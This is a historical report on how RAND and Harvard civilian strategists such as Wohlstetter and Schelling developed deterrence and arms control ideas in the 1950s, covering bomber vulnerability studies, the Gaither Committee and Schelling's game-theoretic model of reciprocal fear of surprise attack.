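# How civilian nuclear strategists built arms control theory outside government and took it into the Kennedy administration, with a comparison to AI governance researchers

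## The nuclear problem in 1957 and the people who took it up

In the late 1950s a small number of American civilians, most of them academics, developed a new way of thinking about nuclear weapons. They worked at the RAND Corporation in California, a research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force, and at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They believed that the danger of nuclear war depended partly on how each side based and protected its weapons, and that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate to make war less likely while remaining enemies. They called such cooperation arms control, to distinguish it from disarmament, the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in itself. In 1961 many of their colleagues took posts under President John F. Kennedy. Researchers on the governance of artificial intelligence have also moved into government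 since 2023, so this report compares the two groups.

### Massive retaliation

When these civilians began their work, American policy rested on the threat of retaliation. John Foster Dulles, President Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state, had set out the policy on 12 January 1954 in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. He said the United States would depend mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", with weapons and at places of its own choosing.

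Much of Dulles's argument was about money. If the United States met every attack locally, and the enemy could choose the time, place and method, American forces had to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, with old weapons and new ones. Security already cost more than $50 billion a year, and the government had projected deficits of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. Dulles compared his alternative to policing, in which householders lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every home, because the prospect of punishment deters most burglars. He argued that "massive retaliatory power" would deter aggressors in the same way, and more cheaply than local defense.

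Many listeners took this to mean that the United States would answer any local attack by dropping hydrogen bombs on Moscow and Beijing. Dulles soon qualified his words. By March, according to Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), Eisenhower had said the doctrine was not new, and Dulles had again called it new, though in more modest terms.

The doctrine's deeper weakness was that it suited a country that could destroy its enemy without suffering the same in return, and that condition was ending. The Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen device in August 1953, only about nine months after the first American one (Nogee 1960, *The diplomacy of disarmament*). Thermonuclear weapons could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In November 1954 William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton who later worked at RAND, argued that a threat deters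 only if it is credible, meaning that the adversary believes the other side has both the means and the intention to carry it out (Wilson 2025). Once the Soviets could answer in kind, they might doubt that an American president would sacrifice New York because Soviet troops had overrun West Berlin. Kaufmann wanted responses in proportion to the attack, which meant spending more on conventional forces, where Dulles had hoped to save money.

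Kaufmann doubted American will, and the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 gave reason to doubt American means as well. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with further work, carry a warhead between continents. Bombers need hours to cross the Arctic and radar can detect them on the way, but an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needs only about half an hour, and the United States had no radar system to detect one. The American deterrent consisted largely of bombers from Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range nuclear arm, parked on a limited number of airfields.

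### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. The word came from criminology. Wilson traces its first use in the American nuclear debate to Senator Brien McMahon in September 1951. McMahon had lectured on the deterrence of crime as a Justice Department lawyer in the 1930s.

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating force. A large arsenal does not guarantee it. Suppose a country keeps 1,000 bombers on 50 airfields, and its enemy can hit all 50 before the crews take off. The country can carry out a terrible first strike, but it has no second-strike capability. In a crisis the bombers endanger their owner, because they give the enemy a reason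 to attack early. The owner has the same reason, since its bombers are useless unless they take off before the enemy strikes. Strategists came to use the word stability for the degree to which mutual deterrence holds up under crises, accidents and false alarms, and a force this vulnerable reduces it.

Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. A first strike is counterforce by definition, but a country can also plan counterforce attacks as retaliation. Officials of the period called a sudden nuclear first strike a "surprise attack" and used the same term for negotiations meant to guard against one.

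### RAND and the Air Force

Project RAND (short for "research and development") began in December 1945 as a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, wanted civilian scientists to keep helping the military as they had during the Second World War. On 14 May 1948 the project became an independent nonprofit corporation. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* describes how the Ford Foundation provided $1 million in operating capital through an interest-free loan and a bank loan that it guaranteed. The Air Force continued to pay for most of the research.

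The Air Force opened its operations, technology, intelligence and war plans to outside analysts at RAND. According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), the founders reasoned that analysts who had access to the Air Force at every level and were free to choose their own questions would produce more valuable work than analysts who served its existing doctrine. Officers also had a weaker claim than usual to know better, because nobody had experience of a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. James Digby, who spent 40 years at RAND, recalled in the same volume that history could teach the staff only a limited amount.

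The Air Force did not always like the results of this freedom. In 1951 it asked RAND where to put new overseas bomber bases, and RAND argued that the bombers might not survive a Soviet attack. RAND's account of such episodes, in an anniversary volume, is proud. Szalai (2014) is much less admiring in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, a dissertation on the RAND strategists, and argues that their ideas lasted because they suited "scientific" and "rational" storylines, not because they matched reality especially well. The dispute is hard to settle because no nuclear war has tested the ideas.

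### The Gaither Committee

RAND's concern with vulnerable bombers reached the president through a study of civil defence. In April 1957 the National Security Council (NSC), where the president and his senior advisers discussed foreign and military policy, called for several studies related to a federal shelter programme. H. Rowan Gaither, the chairman of RAND's board, led the panel for one of them. Robert Sprague, who later directed the panel, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986) that its members agreed to widen the assignment. They reasoned that a well-protected SAC would probably prevent an attack altogether, and that this would be the best protection civilians could have. More than ninety people took part, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, and several RAND analysts contributed.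 Gaither fell ill in September, and Sprague took over with William C. Foster, a chemical company executive, as co-director.

The panel delivered its top secret report on 7 November 1957, about a month after Sputnik. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production published it in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. The panel concluded that existing defences gave the population little protection, so American safety rested primarily on SAC. It also found that SAC itself was open to surprise attack on an ordinary day when its crews were not on alert. The panel judged that, in a period of low tension, a surprise attack by either side might almost completely disarm the other's long-range air force.

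Its first recommendation was an alert system that would let SAC get enough aircraft, possibly 500, airborne with weapons aboard within the warning time that radar would give of approaching bombers. To meet the later threat from missiles, SAC would have to cut its reaction time to between 7 and 22 minutes, depending on the location of the base. The panel also wanted SAC to disperse its aircraft over more airfields and shelter many of them against blast, and it proposed raising the planned initial ICBM force from 80 to 600. It estimated that these and its other highest-priority measures would cost $19 billion over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. Air and missile defences and fallout shelters would cost a further $25 billion.

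According to RAND's history, Air Force planners tacitly assumed that they would somehow get enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first. The panel could offer no assurance that such warning would come. After the formal NSC presentation, Sprague privately gave Eisenhower and a few others figures showing that, on a recent date when SAC was not on alert, only a relatively small number of its aircraft could have taken off in time. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) summarises these figures without giving the numbers.

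Eisenhower thanked the panel warmly but did not adopt its full programme. He told the meeting that the country should neither panic nor become complacent, and he asked whether the panel meant to bring back controls on the economy. Dulles objected that if Americans built shelters and the British and French could not, the United States could write off its European allies, but he emphatically endorsed the need to preserve a deterrent. The NSC ordered further studies, and the administration's budget plans for 1959 included extra money for SAC's alert and dispersal.

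The panel was badly wrong about missiles. It had warned that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959, and its forecast fed public fear of a "missile gap" that never existed. According to the congressional committee's foreword to the 1976 printing, the Soviet Union probably had fewer than a dozen operational ICBMs at the time of the report. The panel's warning that bombers could be caught on the ground had better support, since Sprague's figures came from SAC headquarters.

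### Wohlstetter, Schelling and Halperin

Albert Wohlstetter was the man most closely associated with that warning. He had trained as a mathematical logician before he came to RAND in 1951, and he led the air base research there. His team visited SAC bases, learned in detail how they operated, and brought in engineers to design protection for the bombers. His 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" made him known outside government.

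Thomas Schelling was an economist who studied bargaining and conflict. He interrupted his graduate studies at Harvard in 1948 to work on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. He served in Copenhagen, Paris and Washington before taking an academic post at Yale. After a stay at RAND, he joined Harvard's new Center for International Affairs in 1959. Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control* quotes an interview in which he described himself as "a completely policy-oriented person". In 2005 he received the Nobel Prize in economics for his use of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

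Morton Halperin, who was much younger, grew up in Brooklyn, entered Columbia University at sixteen and took a course there on nuclear deterrence that settled his interests. He was a graduate student at Yale when Schelling gave a talk there, and Schelling then brought him to Harvard. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), Halperin badgered Schelling about the need for a primer on arms control until Schelling agreed to write one with him. They published it as *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961.

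The common name for the whole circle, "RAND strategists", is loose. It fits Wohlstetter well, but Schelling came from Yale, visited RAND and settled at Harvard, and Halperin was a Harvard scholar in his early twenties when he and Schelling wrote their book.

### Disarmament diplomacy before 1958

By 1957 diplomats had been discussing the control of nuclear weapons for eleven years without an agreement. Nogee observed that, with few exceptions, each side had been seeking to disarm the other. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* offers a simple explanation. The Soviet Union usually lagged in military technology and could field large armies, so its leaders called for bans on new weapons. American diplomats preferred to freeze the existing balance because the United States usually led.

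In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the first American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with inspections and no Soviet veto over the findings. The draft he worked from already required other countries to give up control of their uranium at once, in return for an American promise to stop making bombs at an unspecified later date. Baruch added stricter terms, and according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the conditions began to look like deliberate pitfalls. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

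The two sides came closest on paper in the spring of 1955. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) examined the Soviet proposals of 10 May in detail in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, an MIT study. The Soviet Union accepted Western figures for the size of armies and the Western demand for a single control body. It admitted that no inspectors could be sure of finding hidden nuclear stocks, and it proposed a ban on nuclear tests and observers at ports, railway junctions and airfields to guard against surprise attack. But the plan left the inspectors' powers vague, and it would have closed all overseas bases within two years, which would have hurt the United States far more than the Soviet Union.

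Washington did not pursue the offer. At the Geneva summit on 21 July, Eisenhower instead proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet government definitively rejected the idea on 4 August, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). In September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the summit, including those Moscow had just accepted.

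The two governments may have meant their general disarmament plans to fail. Michael Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk, argues that both arranged the steps so that the other side would object. The Harvard Crimson's *Disarmament Prospects*, a critical account from 1961, says Dulles treated the talks as a chance for propaganda and undercut Stassen when Stassen made progress in London in 1957. Bloomfield and his co-authors are more cautious about the Soviet offer of 1955. They write that it may have been a tactic to slow West German rearmament, but that nobody can know because the West never explored it. Their caution seems right for that offer, but it does little to show that the two governments were generally sincere.

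The London talks ended in September 1957. After an exchange of letters the next spring, Eisenhower and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to two narrower meetings of experts in Geneva, one on detecting nuclear tests and the other on surprise attack.

### Timeline, 1954 to 1963

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1954 | Dulles announces the policy of massive retaliation |
| 1954 | Wohlstetter's team at RAND completes its main air base study |
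| May to September 1955 | Moscow makes its disarmament offer; Eisenhower proposes Open Skies; Washington withdraws its earlier positions |
| October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik |
| November 1957 | The Gaither Committee reports to Eisenhower |
| Late 1958 | The Geneva conference on surprise attack ends without agreement; a moratorium on nuclear tests begins and lasts until 1961 |
| 1959 | Wohlstetter publishes "The Delicate Balance of Terror"; Schelling moves to Harvard |
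| Summer 1960 | Harvard and MIT scholars hold a summer study on arms control |
| January 1961 | Kennedy takes office |
| 1961 | Schelling and Halperin publish *Strategy and Arms Control*; Congress creates the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
| October 1962 | Soviet missiles in Cuba bring the two powers close to war |
| June 1963 | Washington and Moscow agree to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline" |
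| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |

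## Wohlstetter's case that American retaliation could fail

### The question the Air Force asked

When Sprague told Eisenhower in 1957 how few SAC bombers could have escaped a surprise attack, Wohlstetter had been working on the problem for six years. In May 1951 Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, had asked him to take on the Air Force's question about overseas bomber bases. Zarate and Sokolski write in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, that he first thought it was routine logistics and agreed only after thinking it over for a weekend. His main collaborators were two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz.

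The Air Force already had a plan for 1956, and Congress had voted $3.5 billion for bases in a single year. The force would consist mainly of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry. Strategic Air Command (SAC) therefore intended to keep most of the bombers at home in peacetime and send nearly all of them to a network of about 70 bases abroad when war began. Roughly half would be operating bases, where the bombers would return after each raid, and the rest staging bases, where they would stop on the way.

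Wohlstetter's team asked which complete system of bases, bombers, tankers and defences would destroy the most Soviet targets for the money if the Soviet Union was bombing the bases at the same time. A logistics study would have looked for the sites that were cheapest to build and supply. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues worked out the combined effect of four distances: from each base to its targets, to the best points of entry through Soviet defences, to its supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base near the Soviet Union was close to its targets but also easier for Soviet bombers to reach.

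### Four ways to base the bombers

The team compared four systems for basing bombers. Two kept overseas operating bases, one close to the Soviet Union and one at an intermediate distance. In the other two, the bombers operated from the United States and refueled either from tanker aircraft alone or by landing briefly at overseas airfields.

Tankers were an expensive way to extend a bomber's range, because each additional tanker added less distance than the one before. The team estimated that a B-47 force using tankers to reach 3,600 nautical miles would cost three times as much as one attacking at 1,750 miles, and a force reaching 5,200 miles would cost ten times as much. A refuelling base on the ground added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. In a simulated campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, a system using tankers cost 3.2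 times as much as one that refuelled on the ground.

Most overseas operating bases were within 100 miles of the sea, with too little radar warning for crews to evacuate their aircraft. A single 40-kiloton bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the exposed aircraft on most bases. Extra radar, fighters and blast protection raised the cost of each bomber by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 per cent. But when the team raised the assumed Soviet attack from 30 to 120 bombs of 100 kilotons each and doubled the number of Soviet bombers, the overseas system cost as much as the one that relied on tankers. Bases at an intermediate distance were the worst option, because their bombers needed many tankers and were hardly any safer.

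Bombers in the United States were not safe either. The team calculated that a Soviet strike using 120 bombs against SAC could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. With adequate warning and crews ready to evacuate, the loss would fall below 20 per cent.

Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended the fourth system, American operating bases combined with overseas refuelling. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a refuelling base near Soviet territory. SAC would have more of these airfields than it needed and would use them irregularly, so Soviet bombers would usually find them empty. If aircraft stay on their bases, the enemy can overcome dispersal by using more bombs, and shelters by using bigger ones, but extra bombs gain him little against an airfield the aircraft have left. The recommendation therefore depended less than the other systems did on guesses about the size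 of the Soviet stockpile.

RAND summarised the results for the Air Force in March 1953 and briefed them widely. By the time the full study appeared in April 1954, Air Force planners intended to fly some B-47 wings from the United States and stage them through overseas bases. SAC later brought many bombers home and used the overseas bases mainly for refuelling, particularly on the return flight. It is hard to say how much RAND influenced these changes. Wohlstetter and his co-authors attributed the change in plans to the growing Soviet stockpile, and acknowledged that the old system contained many elements of the one they preferred. Wohlstetter did not want to abandon the overseas bases. He called them "indispensable" in a later reply to General Smith, an Air Force critic, which appeared in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

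### The 1956 study and the attack from the south

Evacuation requires time, and Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defences planned for the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning. The team's second large study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), examined the missile threat and the safety of bases inside the United States.

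The analysts complained that official war games made defence too easy. In those games Soviet bombers flew over the Arctic into the strongest part of the radar network, which gave SAC hours of warning. RAND assembled engineers, physicists, meteorologists and Air Force officers with bomber experience to plot attacks in which the bombers could go around the radar. They plotted these attacks on maps, using real winds, navigation points and gaps in radar coverage.

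The smallest of these raids used 56 long-range bombers against SAC's 29 American bases in 1956. The aircraft flew singly and in darkness, many of them from the south, where radar coverage was thin. Only one would have appeared as an unidentified aircraft early enough to give useful warning. RAND calculated that the raid damaged or destroyed 86 per cent of SAC's bombers. A larger first wave of 148 bombers, aimed at both SAC's bases and bomb stockpiles in the United States, destroyed 95 per cent of the aircraft. A separate force of 150 shorter-range bombers caught most of the American aircraft overseas. For 1961 the team tested an attack by 250 ICBMs. They assumed that fewer than half the missiles would work, that these would typically miss by five nautical miles, and that a third of SAC's force would be ready to leave within 15 minutes. They still found that the attack would damage about 70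 per cent of the bombers and tankers.

RAND recommended about fifty measures in four groups. The first would force the enemy to send a bigger and more visible raid, the second would improve warning, the third would speed SAC's reaction, and the fourth would let aircraft that escaped regroup and strike. The estimates for the four groups add up to about $3.5 billion over six years. RAND put the programme's cost at about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence.

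Half of the money was for the first group, mostly for concrete aircraft shelters. In the calculations, about 250 early Soviet missiles could destroy 80 per cent of an unprotected SAC, but destroying the same share in shelters built to withstand 200 pounds per square inch would take 16,800. Shelters made such a difference because a warhead had to land close to one to destroy the bomber inside, and early missiles were inaccurate. The Air Force was already carrying out some of the recommendations in 1956, and it planned to increase its American bomber bases from 29 to 55. SAC never built the bomber shelters and relied instead on keeping crews on alert. The Air Force later put its missiles in hardened underground silos.

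### The six hurdles

Both base studies were secret. Wohlstetter (1958) made the argument public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959. He disputed a belief held by Winston Churchill, the leaders of both American parties and most writers on defence, that once two countries had hydrogen bombs, neither could rationally attack the other.

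The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the United States only ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter answered that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that if the Soviet Union fired its whole force at the bombers, the chance of any one surviving would be about one in a million, even if they stood at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters. The public believed that a third of the Strategic Air Command's bombers were in the air at all times, but congressional testimony showed that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and often without bombs.

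Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the weapons that would reach their targets after an enemy attack. He listed six hurdles that a retaliating force must clear in succession. The table applies them to 1,000 bombers, using illustrative success rates that do not come from Wohlstetter.

| Hurdle | Illustrative success rate | Bombers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Operate steadily in peacetime, within budget and without serious accidents | 0.9 | 900 |
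| Survive the enemy's first blow | 0.3 | 270 |
| Receive a decision to retaliate | 0.8 | 216 |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | 0.9 | 194 |
| Get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | 0.7 | 136 |
| Destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation | 0.8 | 109 |

Because the rates multiply, a force that does reasonably well at five hurdles can still fail badly. Only about 109 of the 1,000 bombers succeed. If protection doubles the survival rate from 0.3 to 0.6, about 218 succeed. Buying another 1,000 bombers would produce the same result if all the rates stayed the same, but it would cost as much as the first 1,000.

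Wohlstetter focused mostly on how the hurdles to retaliation affect one another. Keeping many bombers in the air helps them survive, but the expense means the country can afford fewer of them, and air defences can stop a small force more easily. Polaris, the missile submarine then under development, would be hard to find but also hard to reach with orders. The Polaris missile and Minuteman, a new land-based missile, were small enough to move or scatter, but this left little room for decoys and limited the size of their warheads. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that with good blast shelters it would take about 60.

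He applied the same test to Thor and Jupiter, the medium-range missiles that the United States was offering its European allies in response to Sputnik. They would be so close to the Soviet Union that it could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against them as against targets in the United States. Their liquid oxygen fuel made them slow to launch, and two governments might have to agree to fire them. Because the missiles could do a great deal before a Soviet attack but little after one, Wohlstetter feared that Soviet leaders would see them as preparation for a first strike.

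### Fail-safe and false alarms

A bomber force that survives by taking off on warning has to take off on many false warnings. RAND openly accepted this in 1956. Evidence of a well-planned attack would be ambiguous until the bombs fell, and if SAC ignored every ambiguous signal, it might ignore a real attack. But bombers carrying hydrogen bombs toward the Soviet Union could start a war by mistake.

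RAND's solution was a procedure it called fail-safe. After a serious but uncertain warning, the bombers take off and fly to a chosen point on their route, then turn back unless they have received an order to continue. A crew whose radio breaks down therefore goes home, which is the right outcome if the alarm is false and removes one bomber from the American retaliation if the attack is real. The Air Force had adopted the procedure by 1958 and later renamed it "positive control".

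Under the alternative, crews would continue to their targets unless someone recalled them, so a broken radio could begin a nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that SAC launches 500 bombers and each has one chance in 10,000 of missing the recall. The chance that at least one continues to its target is about 5 per cent for a single false alarm and about 63 per cent over 20. Wohlstetter made the same point without figures when he wrote that the probability of accidental war would rapidly approach certainty.

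Fail-safe did not remove the danger of unintended war. The procedure became public in spring 1958, when the Soviet Union complained at the United Nations about SAC flights toward its territory. The complaint rested on an inaccurate press report, but Wohlstetter thought it a mistake to dismiss Soviet fears as propaganda. He conceded that measures that made a deliberate attack less attractive, such as higher alert, dispersal and mobility, also made an unintended war somewhat more likely. Machines could fail, an individual could lose control, or a government could misread the other side's actions. Aerial inspection of the kind Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 would not help much, because a photograph cannot show whether a bomber has taken off for training or for war.

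Missiles made the problem worse, since nobody could reliably call one back. Wohlstetter's remedy was a force that could survive an attack, so it did not have to react to every alarm. He also saw that it mattered whether the enemy had such a force. If each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first, he wrote, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, and waiting would be extremely risky for both. RAND had already argued in 1956 that both countries could protect their forces, and that the possibility of protecting America's was the most important source of stability. Schelling later turned the gunfighters' problem into a formal model.

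### The missile gap

The argument became linked to a forecast that proved false. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service by 1961 or 1962, far more than the United States expected to have. Kennedy made the coming "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign. In August 1960 the secret Corona satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers that could fire ICBMs at the United States, down from their estimate of 50 to 100 three months earlier.

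Wohlstetter later maintained that vulnerability and missile counts were different questions, as he and RAND had already argued in the 1950s. RAND stated in 1956 that matching the Russians plane for plane was strictly irrelevant to deterrence, and Wohlstetter devoted much of his 1958 essay to the mistake of judging deterrence by such comparisons.

RAND estimated that an attacker would need 200 to 300 early missiles to destroy or damage most of SAC's aircraft, and in 1961 the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth of that. It also had far fewer heavy bombers than the 300 or 500 that RAND had assumed in its bomber raids for that year. The absence of a missile gap therefore discredits the study's picture of 1961, but it does much less to weaken the finding about 1956, which depended on 56 bombers and no missiles.

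It also suggests that Wohlstetter was worried about the wrong side's forces. By 1961 the Soviet Union had the few large, unprotected launchers, a kind of force that fails at his second hurdle, surviving an enemy attack. If the balance was delicate then, Moscow had more reason than Washington to fear a first strike. The possibility of an American first strike bears on later American targeting policy.

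### Was the balance ever delicate?

Many of Wohlstetter's contemporaries thought he was solving a problem that hardly existed. George Kennan, the diplomat and historian, thought the American concern with surprise attack was obsessive. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist with wartime experience of military research, concluded from the nuclear stalemate that the West should work out the least it could spend to preserve it. The French general Pierre Gallois argued that even a small country could protect itself with a few nuclear weapons.

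Wohlstetter had good answers to some of Blackett's and Gallois's technical claims. Blackett had wrongly thought it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile. Gallois had calculated that destroying 400 underground launch sites would take between 5,000 and 25,000 missiles, but his result depended on generous assumptions about how well the sites would resist blast.

Their political objection was harder to answer. Bernard Brodie, one of RAND's first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1973 that he had never accepted that the balance was or could be delicate. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in 1969 that any real political leader would regard losing even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. On this view, the 109 successful bombers in the table would be many times more than deterrence required.

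Wohlstetter replied that Soviet leaders might accept terrible losses. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and its leaders might one day prefer a surprise attack to defeat in a smaller war or a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe. He also argued that American uncertainty would not restrain them, because the attacker chooses when to strike and knows his own weapons.

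The second claim is weaker. A Soviet planner would have known his own forces better than the Americans did, but he had never carried out such an attack and could not rehearse it against real defences. Even the successful 56-bomber raid left 14 per cent of SAC's bombers, well over a hundred aircraft, undamaged. RAND expected later Soviet waves to catch most of the survivors, but a leader in Moscow would have had to risk his cities on that expectation. The studies made a strong case that SAC was badly exposed in the mid-1950s and that protecting it was cheap. They gave much less reason to believe that the Soviet Union was close to attacking, and RAND itself did not think an attack was imminent.

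## Schelling's model of a war that neither side wants

Wohlstetter had studied whether a Soviet attack could destroy the American bombers. In early 1958 Schelling began studying how two governments that both preferred peace might attack each other anyway. He was in London on sabbatical from Yale, after spending the previous summer as a consultant at RAND. A run of accidents with aircraft and bombs had started an argument in Parliament and the British press about unintended nuclear war. Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which RAND printed that spring, whether a small chance of attack could grow because each side feared what the other feared, even if both were rational.

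### The armed burglar

The paper became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which came out in 1960 and again in 1980. In it, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both men would rather the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to fire, and the burglar can see that too, so their fear of each other can start a gunfight that neither wants.

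Schelling saw the same danger between the United States and the Soviet Union. He assumed that both governments would prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack, but that if war came, each would rather strike first than second. Each would feel a slight temptation to strike, too weak by itself to make it attack. He wanted to know whether the temptation could build up as each side worked through what the other was thinking.

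Schelling began by assigning a separate probability to each layer of suspicion: the chance that the enemy wants to attack, the chance that the enemy thinks we want to, and so on without end. This failed because each probability was a new guess, unconnected to the one before it. He needed a model in which each side's expectations depended on the other's.

### A game with a threshold

His first model was a game in which each of two players either attacks or holds back. The table gives illustrative values for one player, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The other player's values are the same.

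| | Other side holds back | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 (peace) | 0 (struck first) |
| Attack | 0.8 (strikes first) | 0.3 (both attack) |

If each player is sure that the other will hold back, neither attacks, because peace is worth more than a successful first strike. Schelling then gave each player a probability of attacking when it should not, which could represent an irrational leader, an accidental launch, or a leader who secretly preferred war. He assumed that both players knew both probabilities.

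Call the other side's probability of attack *p*. The expected value of each choice is:

- Hold back: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*
- Attack: (1 − *p*) × 0.8 + *p* × 0.3 = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

Attacking is the better choice when 0.8 − 0.5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.4. Attacking an enemy who would not have attacked lowers a side's payoff by 0.2, the difference between peace and striking first. Holding back when the enemy attacks lowers it by 0.3, the difference between a war in which both attack and being struck first. When *p* is 0.4, the two expected losses are equal, since 0.6 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.3 both equal 0.12.

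Suppose the enemy's probability of attacking is 0.39. Holding back is worth 0.61 and attacking 0.605, so a rational player holds back. At 0.41, holding back is worth 0.59 and attacking 0.595, so the player attacks. The enemy knows this and attacks as well, so war becomes certain.

Schelling used different values (1 for peace, 0.5 for striking first, 0 for joint attack and −0.5 for being struck first), which put the threshold at 0.5. When he gave both players a probability of 0.2, they held back. When he gave one player 0.8 and the other 0.2, the safer player attacked in self-defence, and the more dangerous one attacked too because it expected this. With 0.8 for both, the game became a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

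Schelling had described fear feeding on fear by degrees, but in the game the extra layers of suspicion made no difference. Either one of the original probabilities was high enough to justify an attack, or both players could see that neither was and had nothing further to worry about. When he let the players move in turn, with each turn standing for another round of "he thinks that I think", the outcome was still all or nothing. The historian of science Benjamin Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, describes Schelling as disappointed because he had wanted the game to produce intermediate outcomes.

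Schelling described one odd and useful result of the game in a footnote. He gave one player an accidental attack probability of 0.2 and the other 0.6. The safer player attacks in self-defence, the other responds in kind, and both end up with a payoff of 0. But the safer player attacks partly because it might achieve surprise. If it could not, it would hold back and have an expected payoff of 0.08, and the enemy would gain as well. Schelling concluded that a country in this position should visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pay to improve the enemy's alert system.

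Protecting the forces on both sides has a similar effect. Suppose that shelters and dispersal reduce the value of striking first in the table above from 0.8 to 0.4 and raise the value of being struck first from 0 to 0.2. The threshold then rises from 0.4 to about 0.86, so each side can tolerate far more doubt about the other before it has a reason to attack.

### Seagulls and bombers

Schelling first got the gradual effect he wanted by supposing that the householder and the burglar shoot from nervousness. Each man's nervousness makes the other more nervous, and the chance of a shot rises each time they exchange glances. But he wanted a theory that applied to people who act on calculation rather than nerves.

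In Schelling's model, a war that neither side wants can start with an error in the warning system. A radar operator can mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and provoke a war. More money and better equipment can reduce both errors, but with any given equipment, reducing one increases the other. A government that requires less evidence before it retaliates will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms.

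A frightened but rational government therefore has options between war and peace. It can lower the standard of evidence it requires before attacking, which makes it slightly more likely to attack by mistake. Its enemy sees the greater danger and lowers its own standard, and the first government responds by lowering its standard further.

In Schelling's notation, *R*, the reliability of a country's warning system, is the probability that it detects a real attack in time. *B* is the probability that the country attacks because of a false alarm, and it rises with *R*. Each side picks the combination of *R* and *B* that gives it the best expected result, treating the other side's current choice as fixed, and picks again when the other side changes its choice. The model assumes that a false alarm leads to a real attack. SAC's fail-safe procedure can be seen as a way to weaken the link between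 *R* and *B* for bombers.

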